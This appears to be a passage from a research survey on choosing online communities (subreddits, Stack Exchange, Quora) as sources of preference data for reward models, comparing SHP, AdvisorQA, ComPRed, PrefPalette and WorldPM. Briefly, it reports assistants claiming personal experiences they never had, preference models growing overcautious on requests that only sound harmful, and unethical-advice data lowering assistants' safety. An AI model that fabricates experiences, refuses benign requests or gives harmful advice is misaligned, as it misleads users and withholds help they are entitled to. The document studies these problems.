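The Stanford team's criterion was whether comments "had to be" rooted in some objectivity rather than entirely personal. This depends on what a community's members expect of each other, so an occasional anecdote doesn't disqualify a forum.

The table ranks six subreddits from most objective to most personal. The order is a rough judgement based on each forum's subject. SHP includes all of them except r/AskAmericans.

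| Subreddit | What answers mainly draw on | Role of personal experience | Can another reader check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askphysics | Theory and measurement | Almost none | Usually |
| r/askdocs | Medical knowledge applied to one person | Clinical practice, or having had the illness | Partly, since nobody can examine the patient |
| r/legaladvice | Law, which varies from place to place | How a similar dispute ended | Yes, if the asker says where they live |
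| r/askphilosophy | Arguments and published texts | Very little | The texts, but often not the conclusion |
| r/changemyview | A mixture of facts, values and persuasion | Often part of the argument | The facts, but not the values |
| r/AskAmericans | Members' lives and opinions | Nearly everything | Rarely |

r/askphilosophy is hard to place because "personal" and "objective" aren't opposites. "This drug made me dizzy" is a personal report of a fact, and dozens of similar reports would be some evidence about the drug. "Chocolate is better than vanilla" mentions nobody's life, but no evidence could settle it. Answers in r/askphilosophy seldom rely on the writer's life, yet experts can disagree about which answer is better. In a forum for people with a chronic illness, nearly every answer is a first-hand report, but the reports are about things that happened. Two researchers could apply the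 criterion to that forum and reach opposite decisions.

### Stack Exchange's test for subjective questions

Stack Exchange had to draw a similar line when people proposed sites on less technical subjects. Stack Overflow's *Good Subjective, Bad Subjective* (2010), a blog post, took its solution partly from Moms4mom, a parenting site. Answers there had to rest on something that had happened to the writer or something the writer could back up with a reference. The post gives six marks of a good subjective question:

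- It leads to answers that explain why and how.
- It tends to get long answers.
- Its tone is constructive, fair and impartial.
- It invites people to share experiences rather than opinions.
- It insists on facts and references behind any opinion.
- It is more than social fun.

Stack Overflow's *Real Questions Have Answers* (2011) added five signs of a bad question, adapted from the community site MetaFilter: every answer is equally valid, the asker supplies an answer and wants more like it, there is no actual problem, the question is an open-ended "what if", or it is a rant in disguise. Stack Overflow's help page *What types of questions should I avoid asking?* combines this list with the earlier one.

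The table applies them to five questions. The one about hated languages comes from the 2011 post, and the others are invented.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What do you eat for breakfast? | Leave out | Every answer is equally valid |
| Which programming language do you really hate? | Leave out | Any answer would count as correct |
| My landlord is a thief, am I right? | Leave out | It is a rant |
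| How did you get your toddler to sleep in her own bed? | Keep | Parents can say what they tried and why it worked |
| Should I take a lower salary for a shorter commute? | Keep if the answers give reasons | Experience helps, but the choice depends on what the asker values |

The toddler question passes this test, but a forum of such questions could fail SHP's criterion, because the answers might be entirely about the writers' own children. Stack Overflow treats first-hand experience as support for an answer. In its example, a question about baking cookies, readers learn more from an account of what happened last time than from a list of ingredients. SHP's criterion counts experience against a community if the answers contain nothing else.

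The Stack Exchange test is more useful for building a dataset because a researcher can apply it to individual questions and keep the good ones from a mixed forum. However, it has no fixed threshold, and according to the 2010 post itself, the definition of "too subjective" is somewhat subjective. A question's wording also doesn't guarantee good answers. A user quoted in Stack Overflow's 2011 post pointed to a poll-like question about best practices that got well-written answers, and a practical one about CAPTCHAs (tests that tell people from bots) that got dozens of poor ones. Selecting questions for their long answers could also strengthen a preference model's existing bias towards length.

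Stack Overflow has since relaxed its rule against opinion-based questions. On 19 February 2026, it opened an experiment with such questions to all users, and questions and answers there can now include recommendations based on experience (Stack Overflow (2026)). Anyone who chooses the site for its objectivity should check when the posts were written.

### Reasons to leave personal communities out

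The Stanford documentation states the criterion without defending it, so the arguments for it have to come from elsewhere.

One argument for leaving these communities out is that voters should broadly agree on which answer is better. Gritta and colleagues also looked for this agreement in their topics, and Stack Overflow similarly objects to questions on which every answer is equally valid. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) provides some evidence for the argument. It analysed LMArena votes between chatbot replies to creative and everyday prompts that didn't call for technical accuracy. Voters had a clear favourite in 78.8% of cases, but the researchers concluded that people have no unified preference on such prompts. A vote can therefore record a real preference that other people don't share.

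*AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested agreement more directly. The requests for advice came from r/LifeProTips, a subreddit for practical tips. Ten paid annotators compared 300 pairs of answers without being told which had more votes. They chose the top-voted answer over the runner-up 67% of the time, and over the lowest-ranked answer 83% of the time. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence that upvotes measure helpfulness. The results show that forum members and outsiders share some idea of good advice, although the outsiders disagreed with the votes in a third of the comparisons between the top two answers. Without the same test on r/askphysics, it isn't clear that advice forums do any worse.

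Votes in a personal forum can also be very predictable. Li and colleagues trained their PrefPalette model on Reddit votes and measured how often it picked the comment with more net votes. It was right in 91.8% of pairs from r/confession, where people admit to things they have done, and in 91.6% from r/AskHistorians. Its accuracy was only 80.2% in r/explainlikeimfive and 69.4% in r/NoStupidQuestions. So personal forums can't be excluded on the grounds that their votes are mostly noise. But predictable votes don't necessarily reward helpfulness, since the model also reached 90.6% in r/AskOuija, where members spell out joke answers one letter at a time.

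A stronger argument for leaving them out is that preferences should hold beyond the group that expressed them. A correct explanation of why a cake sank is useful to bakers anywhere, but a vote on a political opinion may only show who was reading. Kumar and colleagues argue that the same two comments would get very different votes in r/askaliberal and r/Conservative. Li and colleagues warn that upvotes sometimes reflect what is popular locally more than what is desirable in general. Neither team concludes that researchers should exclude such communities, but both points support exclusion if the aim is one preference model for everyone.

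The remaining concern is that an assistant could learn to claim experiences it never had. Filtering out first-person answers, as *LIMA* did, would catch many such claims. In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone asked how to stop looking at their phone so much, and an assistant trained on the forum replied, "I went a full year not using social media." This assistant was trained first to imitate forum answers and then to get high rewards from a preference model trained on upvotes, so either stage could have caused the false claim. A second assistant, trained on the same forum with a different method, gave an impersonal list of tips.

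Kumar and colleagues' annotation task contains a similar case. One model, asked which feminist book had changed its life, recommended *The Handmaid's Tale* and wrote that the book had made it realise how much it took for granted. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. Researchers could also address the problem without dropping whole communities, for instance by adding pairs in which the worse answer contains a claim that no machine could truthfully make.

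### Reasons to keep them

People ask assistants about friendships, grief and difficult parents as well as engine repair and baking. Kim and colleagues built AdvisorQA because they saw a need for help with personal dilemmas and few datasets for training models to provide it.

General improvements in language models may not fill this gap. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) evaluated AI and human answers to online requests for advice about well-being. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure of advice quality. Both models are now old, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger preference models improved on objective tests but not on subjective ones.

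First-hand reports can also be the best evidence available, which is essentially Stack Overflow's argument for preferring what people have done to what they think. If someone asks what the first week at home is like after a knee operation, a surgeon can describe the usual recovery, but former patients can add that carrying a cup of tea on crutches was the hard part. However, readers can't check these reports, and people with unusual stories may be keener to post. A good answer might combine several reports, but voting for a single comment doesn't encourage that.

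The third argument is that leaving these communities out involves an easily overlooked choice of values. Kumar and colleagues make a related complaint about pooling, which they say tunes models towards a hypothetical "average" user. *When AI Gives Advice* found that the wording of the question put to judges changed which answers ranked highest, and it calls on developers to be explicit about their target and values. Neither source extends its point to excluding communities, but the extension follows naturally. If a dataset contains only forums for facts and expertise, a model trained on it learns those forums' standard for a good answer as its standard for helpfulness in general.

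PrefPalette gives some idea of what would be lost by leaving out communities built on personal experience. It estimates how much weight each community gives to 19 attributes, nine about style and manner, such as humour and empathy, and ten about values, such as security and tradition. Verbosity was among the most important attributes in r/AskHistorians, while supportiveness had its greatest influence in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum. A model trained on communities like r/AskHistorians but not on support forums might prefer a thorough reply to a kind one even when a user has just lost a parent. The weights are only rough guides, however. When Li and colleagues checked the r/AskHistorians result, the correlation between verbosity and votes was just 0.12.

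Including these communities doesn't make their votes reliable. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses top-rated community advice to study how advice varies and to guide training, but warns that this advice is "not ground truth". Like most forum voters, the study's human judges assessed advice on other people's situations rather than their own, which the paper lists as a limitation.

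### Advice that works but causes harm

An advice forum may also reward advice that helps the asker at someone else's expense. Kim and colleagues made this part of their experiment with AdvisorQA, a dataset of 10,350 questions with an average of 8.9 answers and 164 upvotes per thread. Of the 9,350 training threads, 8,000 come from r/LifeProTips and 1,350 from r/UnethicalLifeProTips, whose rules allow only unethical advice. According to Kim and colleagues, members of both forums judge advice by how helpful it is within their forum's rules. r/UnethicalLifeProTips would therefore meet SHP's helpfulness criterion.

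The team trained its preference model on whole rankings rather than pairs, using the Plackett–Luce formula. This extends Bradley–Terry to a list of K answers, in order from best to worst:

P(ranking) = product over k of exp(r(k)) / [exp(r(k)) + exp(r(k + 1)) + … + exp(r(K))]

The formula multiplies the chance of picking the best answer from the whole list by the chance of picking the second-best from those that remain, and so on. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the best is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The chance of then picking the second-best is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, so the correct ranking has a probability of 0.49. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

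The version trained on five answers per question ranked the top answer above the runner-up 57.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't trained on the forum, and 67% for Kim and colleagues' annotators. Training on every answer reduced accuracy to 56.5%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to noise in the lower ranks. Early answers have an advantage in the ranking, and they didn't describe a time-order rule like SHP's to remove it.

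To find out what the model had learned, the team took 300 pairs of answers on which the model and GPT-4 disagreed and asked annotators why the winning answer was better. When the forum-trained model was right, the annotators mostly mentioned empathy, practicality and creativity. When GPT-4 was right, they more often mentioned ethics, readability and constructiveness. The model had learned from the votes a recognisable idea of good advice that did not put much weight on ethics.

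Kim and colleagues then varied the share of unethical threads in the training data and measured how harmless the resulting assistants were. The table gives scores from an automatic detector, where higher scores mean safer advice. The original model, Llama 2 7B, scored 0.78. Direct preference optimisation trains an assistant on preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model.

| Share of unethical threads | Imitating answers | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
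|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

All three methods produced a safer assistant than the original when they used r/LifeProTips alone, but a less safe one when 14% of the threads came from r/UnethicalLifeProTips. In this experiment, personal advice did no harm by itself, but a small amount of data from a badly chosen forum did a lot of harm. The detector was trained on the same two subreddits, so part of the effect may come from it recognising their styles.

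The objectivity criterion wouldn't have prevented this, because a working trick for cheating a car park's ticket machine is objective. Researchers who take data from advice forums need to check separately what kinds of advice the forums' rules allow.

### ComPRed: communities chosen because they disagree

Kumar and colleagues looked for subreddits that discuss similar subjects but value different answers when they built their dataset, ComPRed. For example, r/personalfinance gives general advice on money, while other finance subreddits serve people on low incomes or people who hope to retire early. The dataset covers 187 subreddits in five themes and contains 1,371,271 training pairs.

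Like SHP, ComPRed includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Kumar and colleagues also required a score ratio of at least 2, kept no more than five pairs per thread, and dropped pairs in which one comment had over five times as many sentences as the other.

They trained two preference models on each theme, both based on Llama 2 7B. One model's input contained only the question and the answer. The other's also included the name of the subreddit, placed before the question. The last two columns show how often each model picked the answer that voters preferred.

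| Theme | Subreddits | Training pairs | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The name made almost no difference in science and a larger difference in politics and gender, as one would expect if communities differ mainly in their values. The history result is less certain because that theme had only 714 test pairs, so its gain of 1.1 points means about eight more correct answers. The gender theme had 18,412 test pairs, so its gain of 1.2 points means roughly 220 more.

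Even the largest of these gains is small, perhaps partly because the question often reveals the community anyway. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post alone, and found that their assistant gained less from the subreddit's name when the classifier was more confident. The relationship was statistically significant but weak.

In the main experiment, the team trained one assistant with subreddit names and one without, then asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit. GPT-4 chose the answer from the assistant trained with names between 55% (gender) and 62% (history) of the time. When the team gave this assistant the name of a random subreddit from the same theme, its answers beat its normal answers in only 41% of comparisons in politics, 44% in science and history, 46% in gender and 48% in finance. These figures would all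 have been close to 50% if the names had no effect on its answers.

Human judges also favoured the community-aware assistant, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. Three people judged each of 239 questions from eight subreddits. The lead was largest in r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), while results in the history subreddits were mixed. The judges' agreement was 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure may overstate their agreement, because when more than three people had judged a batch, the team used the three who agreed most. Fifty-eight percent of the judges used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally, and the team asked those new to it to browse it first.

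These results measure popularity rather than helpfulness. The judges were asked to predict upvotes and to treat factual errors as minor. In one example from r/Conservative, someone wanted a news source that was right about 90% of the time. The ordinary assistant recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, among others. The community-aware one suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all three judges rated its answer higher. Neither answer gave any evidence that its sources were accurate, but the second better matched what the judges thought the community would like.

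Kumar and colleagues warn that models trained in this way could reinforce echo chambers and a community's stereotypes. They also point out that their method treats each community as if its members all agreed, so a conservative who dislikes Fox News gets the majority's answer. A model that links preferences to communities might also make it easier to infer sensitive things about a person's beliefs. The data is in English and comes entirely from Reddit, so the results may not hold in other languages or on other sites.

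### Exclude, pool or label?

Researchers can leave these communities out, mix their preference pairs with those from other communities, or keep them and tell the model which community each pair comes from.

A reward model trained on pooled votes predicts them poorly when communities vote in opposite directions on similar questions. Suppose voters in two forums compare the same two replies to someone who is unsure about having children. Reply A wins 90% of the comparisons in one forum and 20% in the other. If both forums supply equally many pairs and the model's input doesn't identify the forum, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives reply A a 0.55 probability of winning. The reward difference is then only 0.2, and the model's preferred reply matches 55% of the votes. If the input identifies the forum, the model can learn both 0.9 and 0.2, and preferring a different reply in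 each forum matches 85% of the votes.

Each forum's influence then depends on how many pairs it supplies. If the first forum supplied three times as many pairs as the second, the pooled probability would rise to 0.725, even though nobody's opinion had changed. ComPRed contains 113,874 pairs from r/childfree and 68,646 from r/parenting, so a pooled model would learn more from people who don't want children than from the main forum for parents. In practice, the two forums' questions usually differ enough for the model to tell the forums apart.

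The example also exaggerates how much labels help on real data, where they improved accuracy by about one point at most. Both answers in a pair come from the same community, so a label that raises every reward there by the same amount doesn't change which answer scores higher. A label can help only by changing how the model weighs the answers' qualities, for instance by making sympathy count for more in one forum than in another.

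PrefPalette tries to learn these weights more explicitly. Li and colleagues had a large language model rewrite comments with more or less of a single attribute, such as formality, while keeping the meaning. They trained small models to recognise each attribute, then used these models to help a preference model learn which attributes mattered in each community. PrefPalette averaged 84.9% accuracy across 45 test communities, compared with 83.7% for ValueScope, an earlier method that uses posting times but not attributes. The paper's headline 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o is relative, from 57.9% to 84.9%, and GPT-4o was not trained on the communities' votes.

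Such training works better than describing a community in a prompt. Goyal and colleagues got an AUROC of at most 0.62 from prompted models, compared with 0.74 from their best trained ones. However, community preferences learned from votes may not stay accurate for long. Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette on data from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. Either tastes changed quickly or the ordinary test was too similar to the training data, and both would be a problem for a team that wants to rely on the labels for years.

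*KARMA* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It trained a reward model that also received each comment's subreddit and posting time. The model predicted reactions on Reddit better, but an assistant based on Falcon, an open language model, performed worse and less consistently after training with it. *KARMA* concluded that this information predicts votes on Reddit but teaches nothing that carries over to other settings. It added both at once, so the posting times, rather than the subreddits, may have caused the decline. The result is also compatible with ComPRed's, because Kumar and colleagues tested whether answers suited a particular subreddit, and an assistant can get better at that while getting worse at everything else.

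| Policy | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Preferences are more likely to hold for people outside the forum | The model learns little about advice and support |
| Pool | The data covers the widest range of questions | The forums with the most pairs decide contested questions |
| Label | Conflicting preferences stay separate | Someone has to choose a label when the model is used |

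Labelling training pairs by subreddit creates a problem when the assistant is in use, because ordinary users don't specify a subreddit. A developer could guess one from the conversation, which risks stereotyping the user, or ask, which many people would find odd. Using the same label for everyone would bring back the problem of choosing whose preferences count. A developer could also hide the label in some training pairs so that the model learns to work without one, but the model would then rely on pooled preferences whenever the label was missing.

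For a general preference model, the best policy is probably to exclude political and identity-based forums and questions of pure taste, and to pool the rest. This would admit many personal-experience communities that SHP's criterion excludes, such as forums for parents or patients, provided that researchers filter the questions with something like Stack Exchange's test and check the rules on harmful advice. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared all three policies on the same communities. Labels make more sense for a product meant to adapt to particular groups, but its developer also needs a plan for echo chambers.

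Researchers should store the name of the community with each pair, as the Stanford team did, so that others can make a different choice about which communities to include.

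## How does the choice of community change the preference model?

The choice of platform makes a large difference to how well a preference model judges an assistant's answers, but the choice of subject within one platform has made surprisingly little. Subject seems to matter more for predicting votes in a particular forum. Most of the evidence comes from three teams that measured different things, so their results can't be combined directly.

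### Early results from Anthropic and Stanford

In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained separate preference models on pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and a fourth on all three combined. They then trained each model on a small number of examples from seven other tasks: ranking summaries, choosing sensible continuations in HellaSwag, and five kinds of ethical judgement. Every source reduced the number of examples the model needed, even though questions about programming have little in common with ethics.

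This doesn't show which source is best per pair, because Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs and Reddit only 1.1 million. But another of the team's results suggests that models learned similar things from the two forums. Combining a model first trained on Reddit with one first trained on Stack Exchange improved accuracy at ranking summaries by only about half a percentage point.

Models also transferred better to new tasks when Askell and colleagues rewrote each pair so that the model learned to label one answer good and the other bad, instead of learning how the two compare. Models that started on the rewritten pairs were about 5 points more accurate after 500 examples of a new task, and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The team suspected that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the new task ranks things differently.

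Researchers invented a ranking of 676 meaningless symbols and trained models on scrambled versions of it, made by swapping 10, 40, 160 or 640 pairs of symbols. They then trained each model on the correct ranking. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples the model needed to learn the correct one. With enough scrambling, the model did worse than one that had skipped the first stage. By analogy, training on a forum whose voters rank answers very differently from an assistant's users could be worse than using no forum data. Real forums are unlikely to be that extreme, since voters on nearly all of them prefer a relevant answer to nonsense.

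The Stanford team measured the communities more directly, by testing how well a model predicts their votes. According to the Stanford documentation, a single large model trained on all 18 subreddits should pick the preferred answer in 72–73% of test pairs overall, similar to the SteamSHP models, and in 65–80% of pairs on individual subreddits.

Some of that range could be due to chance. r/askcarguys has only 117 test pairs, and a model with a true accuracy of 72% would score between about 64% and 80% on 95% of samples that small. The margin is about 2 points either way in r/askengineers, which has 2,638 test pairs. These margins are somewhat too narrow because several pairs can share a comment.

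The documentation also warns that a model will do poorly on a subreddit unrelated to the ones it learned from, for example if it is trained on r/askculinary and tested on r/askcarguys. It gives no figure for how poorly, so we can't tell from it how much preferences differ between the two communities. The advice to train on the community whose votes the model will predict is still sensible.

### Three platforms with equal numbers of pairs

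For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues controlled for dataset size by training the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on 800,000 pairs from each of Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange. They also trained it on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model made the right choice. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Benchmark | The right choice | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Mathematics site |
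|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | The reply that a Chatbot Arena user preferred | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| PPE-Objective | The correct answer to a question on science, mathematics, code or general knowledge, or the reply that followed instructions | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB | The reply that GPT-4, with human checks, judged more helpful or less harmful | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
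| RewardBench | The better reply in ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, reasoning and safety | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | The reply without errors in chat, code and mathematics, or the safer handling of a request | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

The preference model trained on Stack Exchange scored higher than those trained on the other two platforms on all five benchmarks. Its lead over the better of the two was 2.6 points on PPE-Human and 11.6 on RM-Bench. It also beat ArmoRM, a public preference model with 8 billion parameters, on PPE-Human and RMB, but not on the other three. That is a strong result for a model whose preference training included no annotators' choices or chatbot replies.

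Neither Reddit nor Quora is clearly better. Reddit was 8 points better on RewardBench, Quora was 6.6 points better on RMB, and they were nearly tied on RM-Bench, so a team that used only one benchmark could have favored either community.

The Reddit result is weak evidence about SHP, however. Wang and colleagues don't describe choosing particular subreddits, and they sampled any two replies with different net votes, regardless of which came first. Their Reddit pairs therefore probably include many that the Stanford criteria and the time-order rule would exclude. The experiment doesn't show how 800,000 pairs from communities like r/askscience would have done.

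### One subject can be enough

The most surprising result is that training on votes on proofs helped the mathematics model judge ordinary chat. It scored 83.3 on RewardBench, 1.1 points below the model trained on the whole network, and predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices as well as that model did.

Wang and colleagues then compared the mathematics site with Stack Overflow and with the other 170 or so Stack Exchange sites combined. The three models scored within 2.7 points of each other on every benchmark, whereas the three platforms differed by up to 17.2 points. In another run, the team varied the topics more by drawing more Stack Overflow questions with rare tags. This raised the RewardBench score from 83.3 to 84.8 but lowered the RM-Bench score from 74.9 to 73.6, so variety made no consistent difference.

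They conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic", or independent of the subject. The results don't support a claim this broad. The remaining sites include many technical ones, and the team gave no separate results for sites on matters of taste. The benchmarks also could reveal a preference peculiar to mathematicians only if it affected the choice between two chatbot replies. A safer conclusion is that voters across Stack Exchange reward some of the same general qualities, and that a model can learn these from one large technical site.

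The team also tested how well models trained on one source predicted preferences in another, using the three platforms and HelpSteer2, a small dataset of choices by trained annotators. Of the three forum models, the one trained on Stack Exchange generalised best to the other sources. Some sources are harder to predict than others, so it is fair to compare models only when they are tested on the same source.

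This test makes the platform result more convincing because Stack Exchange votes were also the best of the three at predicting preferences recorded elsewhere, including those of trained annotators. If Stack Exchange had come first only on benchmarks full of code and mathematics, its subject matter would have been an obvious explanation.

### Does filtering make a weak source as good as a strong one?

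Forum votes contain mistakes, so one possible remedy is to keep only the pairs that another preference model ranks the same way the voters did. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, a 72-billion-parameter preference model from the Qwen team.

| Benchmark | Quora, all pairs | Quora, filtered | Stack Exchange, all pairs | Stack Exchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
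| PPE-Objective | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Filtering raised Quora's RewardBench score by 16.4 points but barely changed Stack Exchange's, leaving Quora slightly ahead. The team's explanation is that stricter quality control had already made the Stack Exchange data more reliable. They didn't report the same test for Reddit.

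Wang and colleagues argue that filtering teaches the new model to judge as the filter does, so the model's success doesn't show that Quora's voters were good judges whose preferences had been buried in noise. They also trained models on the discarded pairs, still using the voters' choices as labels. On RewardBench, these models scored 20.3 when trained on pairs with mild disagreement between the filter and the voters, and 15.8 when trained on pairs with strong disagreement. Reversing every choice these models made would have given 79.7 and 84.2, about as good as the models trained on the pairs that the filter kept. The team therefore argues that researchers should treat contradictory votes as real preferences and let the model find what they have in common.

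The objection is right about where the labels come from. The filter keeps only pairs where its label matches the voters' choice, so relabeling the filtered data with the filter alone would produce the same dataset. The votes affect only which pairs are included. Both filtered datasets therefore contain the same model's labels on different pairs, which would explain why the two resulting models score within 1.3 points of each other on every benchmark.

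But the objection doesn't show that the discarded votes were right. Filtering Quora raised the PPE-Objective score from 57.7 to 62.9. Only one answer in each pair is correct on that benchmark, so the filter added some knowledge, and its judgements are hard to explain as taste alone. The poor results from the discarded pairs don't establish whether those votes were right either, because all their labels contradict the filter. A model trained on them would learn the reverse of the filter's judgements even if people had voted at random.

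The new models were not simply copies of the filter, though. In a test with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, a model trained on the filtered data outscored the filter on RMB (76.9 to 72.3) but scored lower on RewardBench (86.9 to 91.9). Using a different filter, or requiring two filters to agree, gave similar results.

Filtering a poor source may well help a team that only wants a better general preference model. But filtering removes the cases where the community disagrees with existing models, which are the most informative ones for a team that wants to learn what the community values.

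### More pairs and larger models

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange for their main experiment and collected about 15 million pairs from it. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test.

The adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a deliberate flaw, such as a false statement or a reply to a slightly different question. Loss on these fell at every model size, roughly following a power law:

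loss ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

Here N is the number of training pairs, and a and b are positive constants. Each doubling of N reduces the loss by the same percentage, so later improvements need more and more data. Rosset and colleagues had needed artificial pairs to teach a small model to recognise irrelevant answers. These results suggest that large numbers of ordinary votes can also teach some of this ability.

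On objective tests, which have correct answers, the benefit depended on the model's size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on one coding test and one instruction-following test, but got worse on another coding test and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The largest model improved on all six. Size probably mattered so much because votes can only help a model recognise correct proofs if it is capable of telling them from wrong ones.

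More Stack Exchange data didn't help on the subjective tests, which used the choices of Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss on these tests levelled off early or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The team's main explanation is style. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, as an earlier section described for length. If the people or models behind a subjective test like long, well-formatted replies, a model that has stopped caring about length will lose points. Wang and colleagues checked this by adding style to the prediction:

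R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

D is the difference between the two rewards. The four Z terms are differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The researchers chose the weights α and β to best fit each test's labels, so that every model benefited as much as possible from the style preferences in those labels. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it was still slightly behind.

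They also found some support in a different test. An assistant wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and the preference model chose one. As its training went on, it chose shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where a language model grades the answers and is instructed to look for concise ones, scores rose until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose grader has no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter model scored highest after only 600,000 pairs.

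Style is therefore part of the answer, but much remains unexplained. Correcting for style hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where more training didn't help either, so style can't be the reason for that failure. On the subjective tests, more data brought no improvement even after the correction. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum voters' preferences conflict with those in the tests in other ways. They corrected only for length and formatting, so differences in warmth or humour, for example, could still matter.

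The performance measure may also explain why loss sometimes rose. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 63% of pairs and always gives its choice a reward 0.5 higher than the other answer. Its average loss is 0.66. If further training raises the difference to 2 without changing any choices, the loss rises to 0.87 because the model is more confident when it is wrong. The style analysis avoids this problem by rescaling the rewards, so overconfidence can't explain the lack of improvement there.

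Some of the test labels may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena in which a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user preferred a reply that claimed to prove the statement, while the preference model correctly gave a higher reward to the reply with this counterexample. A few examples chosen by the researchers can't show how common such errors are.

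More votes also didn't reliably make the models better at judging safety. Loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, but late in training it rose on requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The team thinks the models had become too cautious.

### Why did Stanford find poor transfer and Wang good transfer?

The Stanford team warned that a model trained on cooking questions would do badly on questions about cars. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics did well on almost everything. The two experiments differed in nearly every respect, so these claims conflict less than they seem to.

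| | Stanford | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | At most 45,710, from r/askculinary | 800,000 from each source |
| Model | FLAN-T5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| What counts as right | The vote in an unrelated subreddit | A user's choice, GPT-4's judgement or a correct answer |
| Answers in the test | Two comments by people, both with positive votes | Mostly replies by language models, some with deliberate errors |

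The tests probably account for most of the disagreement. Both comments in an SHP test pair had some support from readers, so predicting which one got more votes requires a sense of what those readers like. In many benchmark pairs, one reply is wrong or misses the question, and readers in nearly any community would reject it. Both results would follow if communities agree on what makes an answer bad but rank good ones differently. Askell and colleagues' results on real tasks fit this explanation, since a rough distinction between good and bad usually transferred better than a detailed ranking.

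The amount of data and the size of the model must also have mattered. A small model trained on 46,000 pairs about cooking can lower its loss by learning which ingredients and techniques cooks approve of, which doesn't help it judge answers about brakes. A larger model trained on far more pairs has to learn qualities that hold across a wider range of questions. Model size is also the most likely reason that Rosset and colleagues' small model, trained on Stack Exchange votes alone, agreed with annotators only 38.3% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model in WorldPM agreed with a different set of human choices 62.8% of the time.

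Kumar and colleagues' results for ComPRed fall between the two. Giving their model the subreddit each pair came from raised its accuracy by at most about one point, so most of what it could learn from votes was either shared across the communities or could be inferred from the question.

These results don't show how well a WorldPM model would do on r/askcarguys. The cross-platform test used votes, but each platform contains thousands of communities, so a model could do well on Reddit overall and poorly in any one subreddit. For predicting a particular community's votes, Stanford's advice to train on that community still applies.

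### Does objectivity explain Stack Exchange's lead?

Stack Exchange's lead may support SHP's objectivity criterion, since most of its questions have checkable answers. But the platforms also differ in several other ways, and Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

Moderation affects which replies voters compare. Stack Exchange removes answers that don't answer the question, so voters choose among serious attempts, while a typical Reddit thread also contains jokes and asides. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict moderation may also explain why Stack Exchange has few very short replies. Length could matter in its own right, because a chatbot's replies tend to run to several paragraphs, and a preference model trained mostly on comparisons of one-line comments has seen little text of that length.

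Communities also differ in who votes. Many people who answer and vote on Stack Overflow are professional programmers, and users must earn the right to vote there. A programmer's vote on code can reflect expertise even when the question is partly a matter of opinion, such as how to organise a project. If voters' expertise is what helps, a forum of experienced nurses discussing difficult shifts might be a better source than a forum of amateurs discussing physics.

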